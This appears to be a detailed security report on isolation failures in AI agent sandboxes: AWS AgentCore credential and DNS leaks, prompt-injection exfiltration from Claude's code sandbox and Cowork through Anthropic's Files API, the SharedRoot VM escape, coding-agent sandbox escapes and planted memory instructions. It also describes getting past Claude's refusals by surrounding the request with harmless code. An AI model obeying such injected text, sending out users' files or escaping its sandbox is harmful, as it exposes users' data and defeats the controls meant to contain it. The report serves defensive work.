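- Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November and told him on 17 November that it had rolled the fix back.
- On 23 December, Amazon said it would change the description of Sandbox mode instead. A week later it sent McQuade a $100 gift card and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.
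- BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. Amazon's public statement said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to find S3.
- On 15 April, Amazon blocked the channel.

The Hacker News (2026) noted that the flaw had no CVE identifier, the number security teams normally use to track a vulnerability. A firm that checks only CVE lists would not have learned of it.

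### What each mode allows since April 2026

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports tests of all three modes on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, lookups of outside names failed. Several Amazon service names still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection. Gebala believes Amazon made the change before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but BeyondTrust's timeline puts it on 15 April. His tests are consistent with both accounts.

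After the fix, Sood returned to Sandbox mode, which could still connect to S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that the interpreter could reach buckets belonging to any Amazon customer, not just the interpreter's owner, and could read and write files in a public bucket even without a role. Sood regained a remote shell by leaving commands in his own bucket for a program in the micro-VM and collecting the results there. He doesn't call this a vulnerability, since Amazon documents the access to S3 and cannot know which buckets a customer needs. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access".

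VPC mode, which Amazon recommends for complete isolation, also had a gap. Gebala attached an interpreter to a private network with no route to the internet, and it could still look up google.com, because the standard DNS server in an Amazon private network resolves outside names for any machine on it. He didn't set up a server to receive data, so it is likely but unconfirmed that data could leak this way. When he added Amazon's DNS firewall with an allowlist of Amazon's own names, the outside lookups failed.

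| Mode | Looks up outside names | Connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anywhere |
| Sandbox, before 15 April 2026 | Yes | S3 |
| Sandbox, in Gebala's and Sood's later tests | No | S3, including other customers' buckets |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Yes | Whatever the customer's network allows |
| VPC with a DNS firewall and allowlist | No | Whatever the customer's network allows |

A firm that followed Amazon's advice and moved from Sandbox to VPC mode without setting up the firewall may have reopened the DNS channel that Amazon has since closed in Sandbox mode. Amazon said in its statement that VPC mode gives customers control over DNS, but customers have to configure it themselves.

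If a role is attached, its credentials are readable in every case the table lists. BeyondTrust's post on privilege escalation, which includes a log from 26 May 2026, shows the same result for the Code Interpreter, the browser and the runtime.

### The same hijack with two roles

Suppose an insurer lets an agent analyse spreadsheets its customers upload. The firm has 30 buckets, one of which holds the uploads, and keeps 12 passwords and API keys in Amazon's Secrets Manager. The interpreter runs in Sandbox mode with the DNS channel closed. One customer's spreadsheet contains a prompt injection, and the agent runs the attacker's code.

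The attacker can already get data out by having the code write to a bucket they control. How much they can take depends on the role's permissions. A role written for this job can read only the uploads bucket. A firm in a hurry may instead have reused the default role from Amazon's starter toolkit, a program that sets up agents with a few commands. According to BeyondTrust, that role could read every S3 bucket in the account and every secret in Secrets Manager, and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases.

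The toolkit creates the role for the runtime, but the interpreter can use it too because both belong to the same Amazon service. BeyondTrust found published examples that reused the role in this way. Unit 42 adds in its second report that the role gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the account. Its researchers used the role to download another agent's software image, which contained the identifier of that agent's memory, the store of its past conversations. With that identifier, they could use the role to read or alter the memory.

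| | Role for one bucket | Toolkit's default role |
|---|---|---|
| Files the attacker can read from inside the micro-VM | 1 bucket | 30 buckets |
| What the copied credentials add on the attacker's computer | Nothing new | All DynamoDB databases, all 12 secrets, other agents' software and memories |
| What still works after the credentials expire | Nothing | The 12 secrets, until the firm replaces them |
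| What the firm must check afterwards | Who read one bucket | Most of the account, and every service that accepts one of the 12 secrets |

Sandbox mode still somewhat limits what an attacker can do with the default role, because the databases and secrets can't be reached from inside the micro-VM. That limit ends once the attacker copies the credentials out, which takes a file of under two kilobytes. Until the credentials expire, the attacker can use them to retrieve secrets that don't expire.

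Even a role limited to one bucket may grant too much access. If 2,000 customers have uploaded spreadsheets, a single hostile one exposes the other 1,999, because the role belongs to the interpreter rather than to the customer whose file is being analysed. Amazon's sample policy for a narrow role also allows writing to the bucket, which this job doesn't need and which an attacker could use to alter other customers' files or plant an injection in them. The firm could avoid both problems by attaching no role and having its own program place each customer's file in the micro-VM before the analysis starts. A hijacked agent would then find little in the micro-VM besides the attacker's own spreadsheet.

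Unit 42 argues that the word "sandbox" encourages customers to attach more powerful roles than they would in Public mode, but gives no figures. After its report, Amazon added a warning to the toolkit's documentation and told Unit 42 that nobody should use the generated roles in production. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports that users are now advised to replace the toolkit with a newer one.

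### What removes the exposure

BeyondTrust points out that customers can create the Code Interpreter and the hosted browser without a role, in which case the endpoint has no credentials to return. The runtime always needs a role. Where the role is optional, omitting it is the best choice for most computer-use agents, because an agent that fills in forms on websites doesn't need access to the owner's cloud storage. Omitting the role doesn't protect files already in the sandbox, which an attacker in Sandbox mode could still copy to an outside bucket.

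On an ordinary cloud server, the owner can switch the metadata service off or block its address for the agent's container with a firewall rule on the host. The rule has to be outside the agent's control, since a hijacked agent with administrator rights could remove a rule inside its own machine. AgentCore's text filter was much weaker because it checked the text of the submitted code, not where the program connected when it ran. Closing the endpoint also doesn't help if the sandbox needs the role to do its job.

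Limiting the role to the permissions a task needs leaves the credentials exposed but reduces what an attacker can do with them. Sonrai suggests a stricter arrangement for agents that use cloud services in predictable ways. The owner writes a small function for each permitted operation, and the agent can call the functions but holds no credentials for the services behind them. A function that returns one customer's file, for example, can't list every bucket. The owner has to write and maintain these functions, so the approach suits an agent with a few routine tasks better than one that explores data freely.

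By default, Amazon doesn't log requests to run code in the Code Interpreter. Customers can turn on extra logging, but it leaves out the code itself unless they also set up a separate log. For the hosted browser, BeyondTrust found no log of what happens inside the automation channel. Amazon does log many actions taken with stolen credentials, but it records them under the interpreter's name, so they can look like the agent's normal work.

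An ordinary allowlist can miss all of this. A request to the metadata endpoint never leaves the provider's equipment, so it doesn't pass through the firewall or proxy that usually enforces the list. A DNS lookup goes to a DNS server that makes the onward requests itself, so a list that covers only connections doesn't apply to it. And if the list includes S3, it may permit every customer's buckets, including the attacker's. The owner needs a separate control for each: no role or a closed endpoint for the metadata request, a DNS firewall for lookups, and a rule that names the permitted buckets for S3. For the S3 rule, Sood recommends VPC mode with a policy on the network's connection to S3 that refuses every bucket the agent doesn't need.

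## Files sent out through a permitted address: Claude's code sandbox and Cowork

Code running in AgentCore's Sandbox mode could write to an attacker's storage bucket because Amazon permitted the whole S3 service, which all its customers share. The sandbox in which Claude's chat product runs code had the same kind of weakness, as did Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. In both, files could get out through Anthropic's own address.

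### Cowork's original design

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, according to @IT's *「Claude Cowork」にファイル流出の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The user chooses a folder, and Claude reads, edits and creates files in it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had relied heavily on users to approve its commands. Anthropic decided that it could not expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that did not depend on their decisions.

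Cowork ran inside a VM on the user's own computer, with the chosen folder and a folder of Claude's settings mounted in it. Anthropic writes that nothing else on the host was visible. However, The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers later found the Mac's whole disk shared into the VM, where ordinary programs could not see it. Login credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and the VM received only a limited token for the session. An allowlist restricted the VM's outbound network traffic.

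Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the VM, and no outside program could exempt a command from confinement. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unconfined. Cowork's loop still had to call the model on Anthropic's servers, so the allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com.

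Anthropic accepted that a hijacked Claude could damage the chosen folder. It designed Cowork so that Claude could reach only that folder, at least until the user connected other services.

### Rehberger's upload from Claude's code sandbox, October 2025

The chat product's sandbox is a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. By October 2025, code in this container could access the network. The default setting, "package managers only", permitted a short list of sites, mostly sources of software libraries. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Johann Rehberger writes that he noticed api.anthropic.com at the top of the list and wondered whether an attacker could use it to send a victim's data to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

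Anthropic's Files API made this easy because it lets customers upload files of up to 30 MB to their accounts from a program. Rehberger put a prompt injection in a document and, playing the victim, asked Claude to summarise it. Claude used its chat search feature to retrieve the victim's latest conversation and saved it as a file in the sandbox. It then ran code that used Rehberger's API key to upload the file to the attacker's account, where he could open it.

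The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because a readable API key in a document looked suspicious. Disguising the key didn't reliably prevent the refusals, but surrounding the request with harmless code did.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying that it concerned model safety. He blamed the default network settings and called the problem a security vulnerability, arguing that safety protects against accidents and security against adversaries. On 30 October, after he had published his findings, Anthropic told him that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed his. SecurityWeek also reported the reversal.

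He suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

### PromptArmor's upload from Cowork, January 2026

On 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor published the same attack against it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes what the victim did:

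1. The victim connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The victim uploaded a Word document that posed as a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. People share such files online. This one contained a prompt injection in tiny white text on a white background.
3. The victim asked Cowork to analyse the property files using the skill.

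Claude followed the hidden text and uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account, again with the attacker's key. The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. The attacker could then ask Claude about it from their own account. Cowork never asked the victim for approval.

The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In another test, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker after a user who was building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

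The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* notes that Anthropic had advertised building Cowork in a week and a half. Haste might explain why a problem Anthropic had known about since October reappeared in Cowork, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

Anthropic's advice at launch put much of the responsibility on users. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the support page warned them about giving Cowork sensitive files and told them to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to have Cowork organise their desktops, where sensitive files often end up. It agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to ask ordinary users to recognise a prompt injection.

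*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's VM and change how it interacted with the API. Anthropic's later engineering account lists the case among risks the company missed and describes a fix. The account does not name the finder. It places the malicious file in the shared folder, whereas the victim in PromptArmor's demonstration uploaded it, but the other details match.

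### Why the VM and the allowlist both worked

Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The VM kept the attacker away from the rest of the computer and the credentials in the keychain, but the user had deliberately made the stolen file available to Claude. The allowlist also worked as Anthropic had designed it, because the destination matched an entry on the list.

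The allowlist checked the address, which identifies the service, but the API key determines whose account receives the upload, and anyone can open an account. Keeping the user's credentials on the host made no difference because the attacker supplied their own key inside the malicious document. In the Devin and AgentCore cases, the attackers had to get a credential out of the sandbox.

The upload was also hard to notice. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looked like one from any other customer's program. The VM runs as a single process on the user's computer, and security software there cannot inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

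A permission prompt would probably have helped little. Claude Code asks the user when a command tries to contact a new domain, but api.anthropic.com was already on Cowork's list of permitted domains. Even if Cowork had asked, the user would have seen an Anthropic product requesting a connection to Anthropic. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

Anthropic argues that defences inside the model could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. This seems too strong, since Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's document. But an attacker needs only one version that works, and Rehberger eventually found one that Claude accepted.

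The channel was also faster than AgentCore's DNS channel, which would have needed about 670,000 lookups to send the 30 MB that the Files API accepts in one upload.

### Anthropic's fix: a proxy that checks the token

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing an address allows every function available there. Cowork needed api.anthropic.com to call the model, but the entry also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

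The fix is a proxy that intercepts the VM's traffic to that address. It forwards only requests that carry the token Cowork issued to that VM for the session. A hijacked agent might still be able to upload a file to the user's own account, but the attacker could not read it there. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf, which could have given the attacker another way to send data out. The token rule closely resembles the one Rehberger proposed in October.

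To check the token, the proxy has to read encrypted traffic. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis of the app's code, logs and disk image, Cowork creates a new certificate authority each time the VM starts and makes the VM trust it. A certificate authority certifies the identity of websites, so the proxy can then impersonate api.anthropic.com, decrypt the request and inspect it.

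Anthropic says the proxy runs inside the VM, because the session's requests can be identified only there, while Pluto Security says it runs on the host. If it runs inside the VM, an attacker with administrator rights there might be able to disable it. The Hacker News reports that researchers obtained such rights in July 2026 through a flaw in the VM's kernel, but does not report an attack on the proxy.

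Docker Sandboxes might have prevented this theft with a proxy built for a different purpose. The proxy replaces the key in a request with the user's real key, so an upload with an attacker's key should end up in the user's account. This is an inference from Docker's description, and it would hold only if the proxy replaced every form of credential that the service accepts.

Since July 2026, Cowork has by default run code on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a mandatory proxy outside this cloud sandbox that programs inside cannot reconfigure or bypass. This should protect the proxy even from an attacker with administrator rights in the sandbox. The overview says the proxy restricts destinations but does not mention an account check, so it is unconfirmed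 whether cloud sessions apply the same token rule.

### Which other permitted services accept uploads

In the local version that Pluto Security examined, the proxy decrypted only the traffic to Anthropic's API. For connections to GitHub, npm and the Python package library PyPI, it checked the names and then let the traffic through unread. The token rule therefore covers only one entry on the list. Rehberger suspected that other entries in the chat sandbox's default list would allow similar attacks, but he did not demonstrate any.

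An attacker can send files out through a permitted service if it accepts uploads from any account holder at the permitted address. Many common services do, because one address serves all their customers. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a post by the security vendor Formal, gives two examples for a coding agent's container: publishing an npm package containing a secret, and posting the secret to GitHub as a gist (a short shared text).

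| Permitted service | How files could reach the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Upload to the attacker's account | Rehberger and PromptArmor did this |
| Amazon S3 | Write to the attacker's bucket | Sood sent command results this way from AgentCore's Sandbox mode |
| GitHub | Post a gist, or send files to the attacker's repository | Formal describes the gist without reporting a test |
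| npm | Publish a package that contains the files | Formal describes this without reporting a test |
| PyPI | The same | An inference; PyPI takes uploads at a separate address, which the list may not include |
| Team chat services | Post to a workspace the attacker controls | An inference from how such services share one address among customers |

A private GitHub repository would suit an attacker better than an npm package. The package is public, so other people could find the stolen files and the registry could remove them. Whether an attacker could publish to PyPI depends largely on how the owner writes the allowlist. An entry for only the download addresses should block publishing, while "*.pypi.org", which covers every address under that name, would permit it. Anthropic always includes the broader entry in the sandbox allowlist of another of its products.

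GitHub is harder to restrict by address. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for its Claude Science product, explains that code uses the same GitHub domains to download repositories and to upload changes. A developer who permits GitHub so an agent can download a library therefore also lets the agent send files out, unless something other than the allowlist prevents it.

One remedy is a read-only rule like Cloudflare's. Superconductor, a platform for coding agents, applies such a rule to new entries by default. The rule would have blocked both Files API attacks, but it would also have blocked calls to the model, because those calls submit the conversation. Cowork's original design therefore could not have applied it to api.anthropic.com.

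A hijacked agent could still leak stolen text by opening a page on the attacker's site with the text in its address. For this reason, Anthropic restricts the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat product to addresses that the user typed or a search returned. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool could also open links embedded in web pages, including pages an attacker had written.

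### Four egress policies compared

| Policy | What a hijacked agent can still do | Tasks it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Open egress | Send files to any server and take orders from it | None |
| Domain allowlist | Send files to the attacker's account at any listed service that accepts uploads | Web research, suppliers' forms and anything else on unlisted sites |
| Allowlist tied to the user's account | Misuse what the user's own account can reach | Work that involves other people's accounts or repositories |
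| No network | Alter files in the shared folder and mislead the user | Installing software, fetching current data, using online accounts |

A plain domain allowlist stops the simplest thefts. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Along with ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only controls on files and outbound traffic could have stopped this, since the instruction came from the user. An allowlist without the outside address would have blocked the transfer, but it would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, which used an address the product needed.

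Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, the documentation for Claude Code's cloud sessions, shows how allowlisted access can be tied to an account. All GitHub operations pass through a dedicated proxy, which checks a limited credential from the VM and replaces it with the user's real one. An attacker's own GitHub key should fail that check. GitHub API requests work only for repositories attached to the session.

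The restrictions also get in the way of ordinary work. Claude cannot download a source archive from an unattached repository, even a public one. The proxy blocks GraphQL, a query language that some of GitHub's command-line tools need for handling issues and proposed changes, so Claude has to use another interface. The proxy also blocks deleting branches (parallel versions of the code) and publishing tags (labels that usually mark releases).

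A hijacked agent can still push to any branch of an attached repository unless the owner has protected that branch on GitHub. If the repository is public, the agent could put private files there for the attacker to read. The push would come from the user's own account, so a check on the account would find nothing wrong.

Each service also needs its own version of this check, because services identify their customers in different ways. Anthropic has built one for its own API and one for GitHub. A firm whose agent uses 15 outside services would need up to 15 sets of rules, and a proxy that can decrypt the traffic to each service. That probably makes the check practical only for the few services that accept uploads and that the agent cannot work without.

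**No network.** Cutting off network access would have stopped both Files API attacks. PromptArmor's victim would have lost almost no functionality, since analysing documents in a local folder rarely requires a website. Anthropic offers this setting for Claude's code sandbox, which then has only the software installed in advance. It is the default for Cowork's Enterprise customers. The original Cowork could not have used it, because the agent loop ran inside the VM and had to reach the model. Anthropic has since moved the loop out of the local VM, mainly because the whole product was unusable when the VM failed to start. This should also make it possible to cut off the VM's network without stopping the agent.

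The network setting may not cover every route out. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub traffic and connected services bypass the session's allowlist, so they remain available when the network is restricted. In Cowork, Pluto Security found that DNS lookups failed inside the VM, which closes the channel that AgentCore had left open. But it also found that Cowork browsed through the user's own Chrome on the host, where the VM's network rules did not apply. To keep a folder of loan files private, a user therefore has to switch off the sandbox's network, turn off browser control and disconnect outside services.

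## Shared folders, stored disks and the clipboard: Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Switching off a sandbox's network does not protect the files it shares with its host. Cowork has to share some files because the user's documents are on their computer, while the code that processes them runs in a VM. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that on Macs, Cowork shared the computer's whole disk with the VM, and that an agent inside the VM could access it.

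### How SharedRoot worked

Oren Yomtov, Accomplish AI's principal security researcher, connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. He told The Hacker News that the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, and no permission prompt appeared. Accomplish AI calls the attack SharedRoot.

Inside the VM, each Cowork session ran under its own temporary account without administrator rights. A background program with administrator rights gave that account access to the folders the user had connected. But the VM also had the Mac's entire file system mounted with write access, in a place only the VM's administrator could open. Ordinary Linux account permissions, enforced by the VM's own kernel, therefore kept the agent out of the user's other files.

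The kernel had a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, in code that edits network traffic. An ordinary account normally can't use that code, but Cowork's VM allowed a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program set up a private network and act as administrator there. This gave the agent access to the flawed code. By exploiting the flaw, the agent became administrator of the whole VM and could open the mounted disk.

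The hypervisor, which separates the VM from the Mac's memory and programs, kept working throughout the attack. The attack did not need to bypass it, because the agent got the files through the sharing channel that Cowork had set up, with the rights of the logged-in Mac user. Those rights cover the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials, but normally not other people's accounts on the same Mac.

An attacker could also have used write access to run programs on the Mac itself, by changing a startup file in the user's home folder that the Mac runs whenever the user opens a terminal window. This is an inference from the access Yomtov described, and the published accounts do not report that he tried it.

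Yomtov sent the test message as the user, so the test does not show how often a prompt injection would achieve the same result. An attacker might not need the model's cooperation, though, if the agent installed a software package that contained the attack. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, found no confirmed use of SharedRoot against real victims. It also says the attack works only if Cowork is running locally, the VM kernel has the flaw, the attacker has a way to reach the flaw, and the share is writable.

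About 500,000 Mac users ran Cowork locally and could have been attacked, according to Accomplish AI. Techzine notes that this figure is the company's own estimate.

### What Anthropic had said about the mounts

In its May 2026 description of Cowork, Anthropic wrote that the VM could access only the chosen folder and a settings folder. This was true for the temporary user account that the agent normally used, but not for an agent that became the VM's administrator, a possibility Anthropic had planned for. The description lists six isolation mechanisms. Two are enforced from outside the VM's kernel and would still work against an administrator inside the VM. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because these two were supposed to provide the main protection.

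With the whole disk mounted, the VM's kernel enforced the limit on which files the agent could reach, so that limit would not survive a compromise of the kernel. The start date of the wider mount is unconfirmed. Anthropic's sentence describes the first version of Cowork, and the company had since moved the agent loop out of the VM, so the mount may have been added in a later version.

The mount was probably a convenience. A user can connect another folder mid-session, which is easier if the VM already has the disk and only has to expose another part of it. Otherwise, the VM may have to restart. In Cowork on Windows, for example, if a user maps a network drive after the VM has started, shell commands can't reach the drive until the VM restarts, according to Anthropic's documentation for an edition of Claude Desktop that works with third-party providers.

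Yomtov argues that patching the kernel will not solve the problem, because flaws of this kind regularly appear in the same part of Linux and leave users "structurally one bug behind". That is a good reason not to rely on the VM's kernel as the last protection for the user's files. Accomplish AI recommends several changes that would make these flaws harder to reach, such as stopping ordinary accounts from creating private networks. Its most useful recommendation is to mount only the connected folders, so that an attacker who became the VM's administrator through any kernel flaw would find no files on the Mac beyond those the agent could already use.

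As a fallback, the company suggests mounting the whole disk read-only, which would protect much less. The attacker could no longer change a startup file but could still read the SSH keys, and PromptArmor's upload from Cowork shows how an attacker can send out a readable file through a permitted address.

### A closed report and a new default

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative", which companies generally use for reports they find useful but don't plan to act on. The Hacker News says in one place that the flaw was patched and in another that Anthropic issued no fix. The second seems more accurate, because the change was to where Cowork runs by default. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* says that people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden its configuration. Cowork is meant for office workers,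 very few of whom could reconfigure a Linux VM.

The cloud sandbox that Cowork now uses by default does not mount the user's disk. When Claude needs a local file, it sends a request to the Claude Desktop app on the user's computer. The app gives access only to connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. An attacker who becomes administrator of the cloud sandbox still can't reach the user's other files, because the app runs this check on the user's computer. Anthropic also says that the sandbox can't contact private networks or cloud metadata addresses, the route that exposed credentials in AgentCore.

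The new arrangement depends on the app's checks, so a flaw in them could expose files again. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's servers also process every local file Claude opens, which some firms may not accept. A hijacked agent can still read and change the connected folders whenever the app is open. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does.

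On the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run there, while new ones run in the cloud. Organisations with existing desktop installations can also keep using local sessions. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the local VM still mounts the whole disk.

### What the sharing modes limit

Cowork offers three modes for sharing a folder. They apply to the folder the user meant to share, so they would not have stopped SharedRoot.

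| Mode | What a hijacked agent can do in the folder | What the mode prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read every file and try to send it out | Changed, deleted and planted files |
| Read-write, no delete | Also add files and change existing ones | Deletion |
| Read-write | Also delete files | Nothing inside the folder |

The no-delete mode mainly protects against mistakes. An attacker who wants to destroy a contract can overwrite its text, which does the same damage unless the user has a backup. Cowork also asks for permission before permanently deleting a file, under every approval setting, but that prompt doesn't cover overwriting either.

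Read-only mode suits material the agent only needs to consult. An accountant could share ten years of client records read-only and give the agent a separate, empty folder for its report. A hijacked agent could still leak all the records, but it could not falsify them, and the accountant would have only one folder to check afterwards. Anthropic gives administrators a similar example, in which staff can write to their own Claude folder but only read a shared reference folder.

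The same documentation warns administrators against listing a whole home folder, even as read-only, because Claude can read everything in it, including SSH keys. The read-only setting applies only to Cowork, so Claude's coding sessions in the same app can still change the folder.

A mode also has to work as labelled, which the read-only setting in Docker Sandboxes at one point did not.

### Links that lead out of a folder

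A symbolic link is a small file that contains the location of another file or folder. Programs that open the link usually open that file or folder instead. If an agent can write to a folder called Invoices, an attacker who hijacks it can have it create a link there, named "March", that points to the folder with the user's SSH keys.

Whether this works depends on which program follows the link. A program inside a VM follows it to a location on the VM's own disk, where there is normally nothing of interest, while a program on the host finds the real keys. In local Cowork sessions, Claude's tools for reading and writing files run on the host, outside the VM, so they need a check that catches such links.

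A program should work out a path's real location before checking whether it is inside the permitted folder. If it checks only the name, it approves the link "Invoices/March", which is inside the folder, and then follows it to a location outside. Anthropic mentions this as a mistake for other developers to avoid, and according to its administrator documentation, Cowork compares the real location with the permitted folders. This blocks links that lead outside those folders, as well as paths that use ".." to climb out of them.

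The file's real location can still change between the check and the opening. CVE-2026-79994, the unconfirmed flaw in Docker Sandboxes, reportedly worked this way. The safest design avoids this by opening the file once and then checking the file it opened.

Users can also create the problem themselves, perhaps without realising it. If a working folder contains a link to a shared company drive and the software follows the link without checking it, connecting the folder could give the agent access to the whole drive.

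### Files that a trusted program runs later

A hijacked agent can sometimes get code to run on the host by writing a file in the shared folder, which it is allowed to do, and waiting for a program on the host to use that file. This requires no kernel flaw, link or forbidden access.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes sandbox escapes that the security firm Pillar Security found over several months in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* gives two examples. A Python extension in the code editor checks the project folder to find which copy of Python to start, and a Git integration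 scans the project automatically. If the agent has altered what these programs read, they can start the attacker's code with the user's rights.

According to The Next Web, three vendors issued patches, and Google lowered the rating of the two findings about its products. The patches close particular paths, but programs on the host still trust a folder that a hijacked agent can write to. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar's researchers consider this a trust problem rather than a classic sandbox escape, despite the title of their series.

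Pillar had described a related attack on Cursor in January 2026, CVE-2026-22708. Programs often read their settings from environment variables, and one of these variables names the program that Git uses to display its output. Cursor let the agent change these variables without asking, even when the user had approved no commands. A hijacked agent could set that variable to the attacker's program, and Git would run it when the user later approved a harmless Git command. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it in version 2.3.

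@IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports Docker's account of what the same attack would do in Docker Sandboxes. The attacker's program would still run, but inside the micro-VM, where there is no private SSH key file to copy. If it altered a terminal startup file, the change would affect only the micro-VM's copy, which disappears with the sandbox. Docker names the shared project folder as an exception. By default the agent works on the live folder on the host, so it can change the project's Git hooks and build scripts, which then run on the host the next time the developer uses them. Git's usual list of changes does not include hooks, so a developer who reviews that list before accepting the agent's work would miss a changed hook.

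Cowork's users are less likely to run Git, but office files can contain programs too. A spreadsheet can hold macros, small programs that run when the user opens the file and allows them. Microsoft Office blocks macros in files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet. A spreadsheet that an agent creates in a local folder may lack that mark, and the user expects the file and has reason to trust it. None of Pillar's four products is an office agent, so it is unconfirmed how well this would work against Cowork's users.

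The remedies differ in how much they interfere with work. Besides blocking writes to configuration files, NVIDIA recommends running the whole code editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. A setting planted by the attacker can then take effect only in the sandbox, where the attacker already is. Docker offers an option that gives the agent a private copy of the project. The developer has to spend a little time bringing the finished changes back to the original, and still has to read them. The closest equivalent for an office worker is to have the agent save its output in a separate folder and to refuse macros in anything it produced.

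### What remains after the machine is reset

Deleting a hijacked machine removes only what was stored on it. Many agent products store some data elsewhere so that the next session can continue where the last one stopped, and an attacker can use that storage too.

| Where the data is kept | What an attacker can leave there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own disk | Programs, altered startup files | Deleting the machine together with its stored disk |
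| A snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine | The same, if someone saves the copy after the hijack | Going back to an older snapshot |
| A persistent volume or shared folder | Altered scripts, documents with a prompt injection | Checking the files or restoring a backup |
| The agent's memory and instruction files | A false preference or standing order | Reading and deleting the entries |

A VM's disk is usually one large file on the host, called a disk image. The attacker's changes to the disk survive a restart if the next session uses the same image, but not if it starts from the vendor's original. The image also needs protection on the host, because a program that can write to it can change the system in which the agent will start, and anyone who copies it gets whatever earlier sessions left there.

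In the third-party edition of Claude Desktop, Cowork's VM can keep running between sessions. If sessions there also run under separate temporary accounts, as they did in the version Accomplish AI tested, those accounts are the main protection against anything an earlier session left behind. An attacker who became administrator could bypass them and leave a program in place to affect the next session. No published test of Cowork covers this attack.

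A firm might save a snapshot of its agent's VM every night and keep the last seven. If an attacker hijacks the agent on a Tuesday afternoon and installs a program, every snapshot from that night onwards contains it. If the firm notices on Friday and restores Thursday night's snapshot, it restores the program too. It has to go back to Monday night's snapshot and lose the work done since. If it notices the following Tuesday, all seven snapshots contain the program. Some snapshots also save the machine's working memory, including keys and open logins, so they need the same protection as a password.

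A persistent volume is storage that exists independently of the container or VM that uses it, so a new machine with the same volume attached gets the old files back. A shared folder works the same way. In Docker Sandboxes, the supported agents share one store of skills unless the developer turns this off when creating the sandbox. A hijacked agent in one sandbox can change a skill, and the next sandbox that loads the skill will follow the changed version. Docker says skills in the store do not run on the host, so the risk is limited to other sandboxes.

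**Memory.** Attackers can plant instructions for future sessions without leaving any program behind. Anthropic names four places that a session reloads: the product's memory of the user, instruction files in the project, mounted folders, and the working files of scheduled and long-running agents. An injection in any of them takes effect every time the agent starts. A planted memory can be harder for security software to spot than a malicious program, because it can be one plausible sentence, such as a preference for sending copies of finished reports to a certain address. Anthropic expects products to need classifiers that inspect this material at the start of a session.

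Anthropic creates a new sandbox for each Cowork cloud session and destroys it at the end, so an attacker's program does not survive. But the sessions and files are saved to the user's Claude account, so a document that a hijacked agent altered in one task can hijack the agent again in a later one, even though the sandbox is new.

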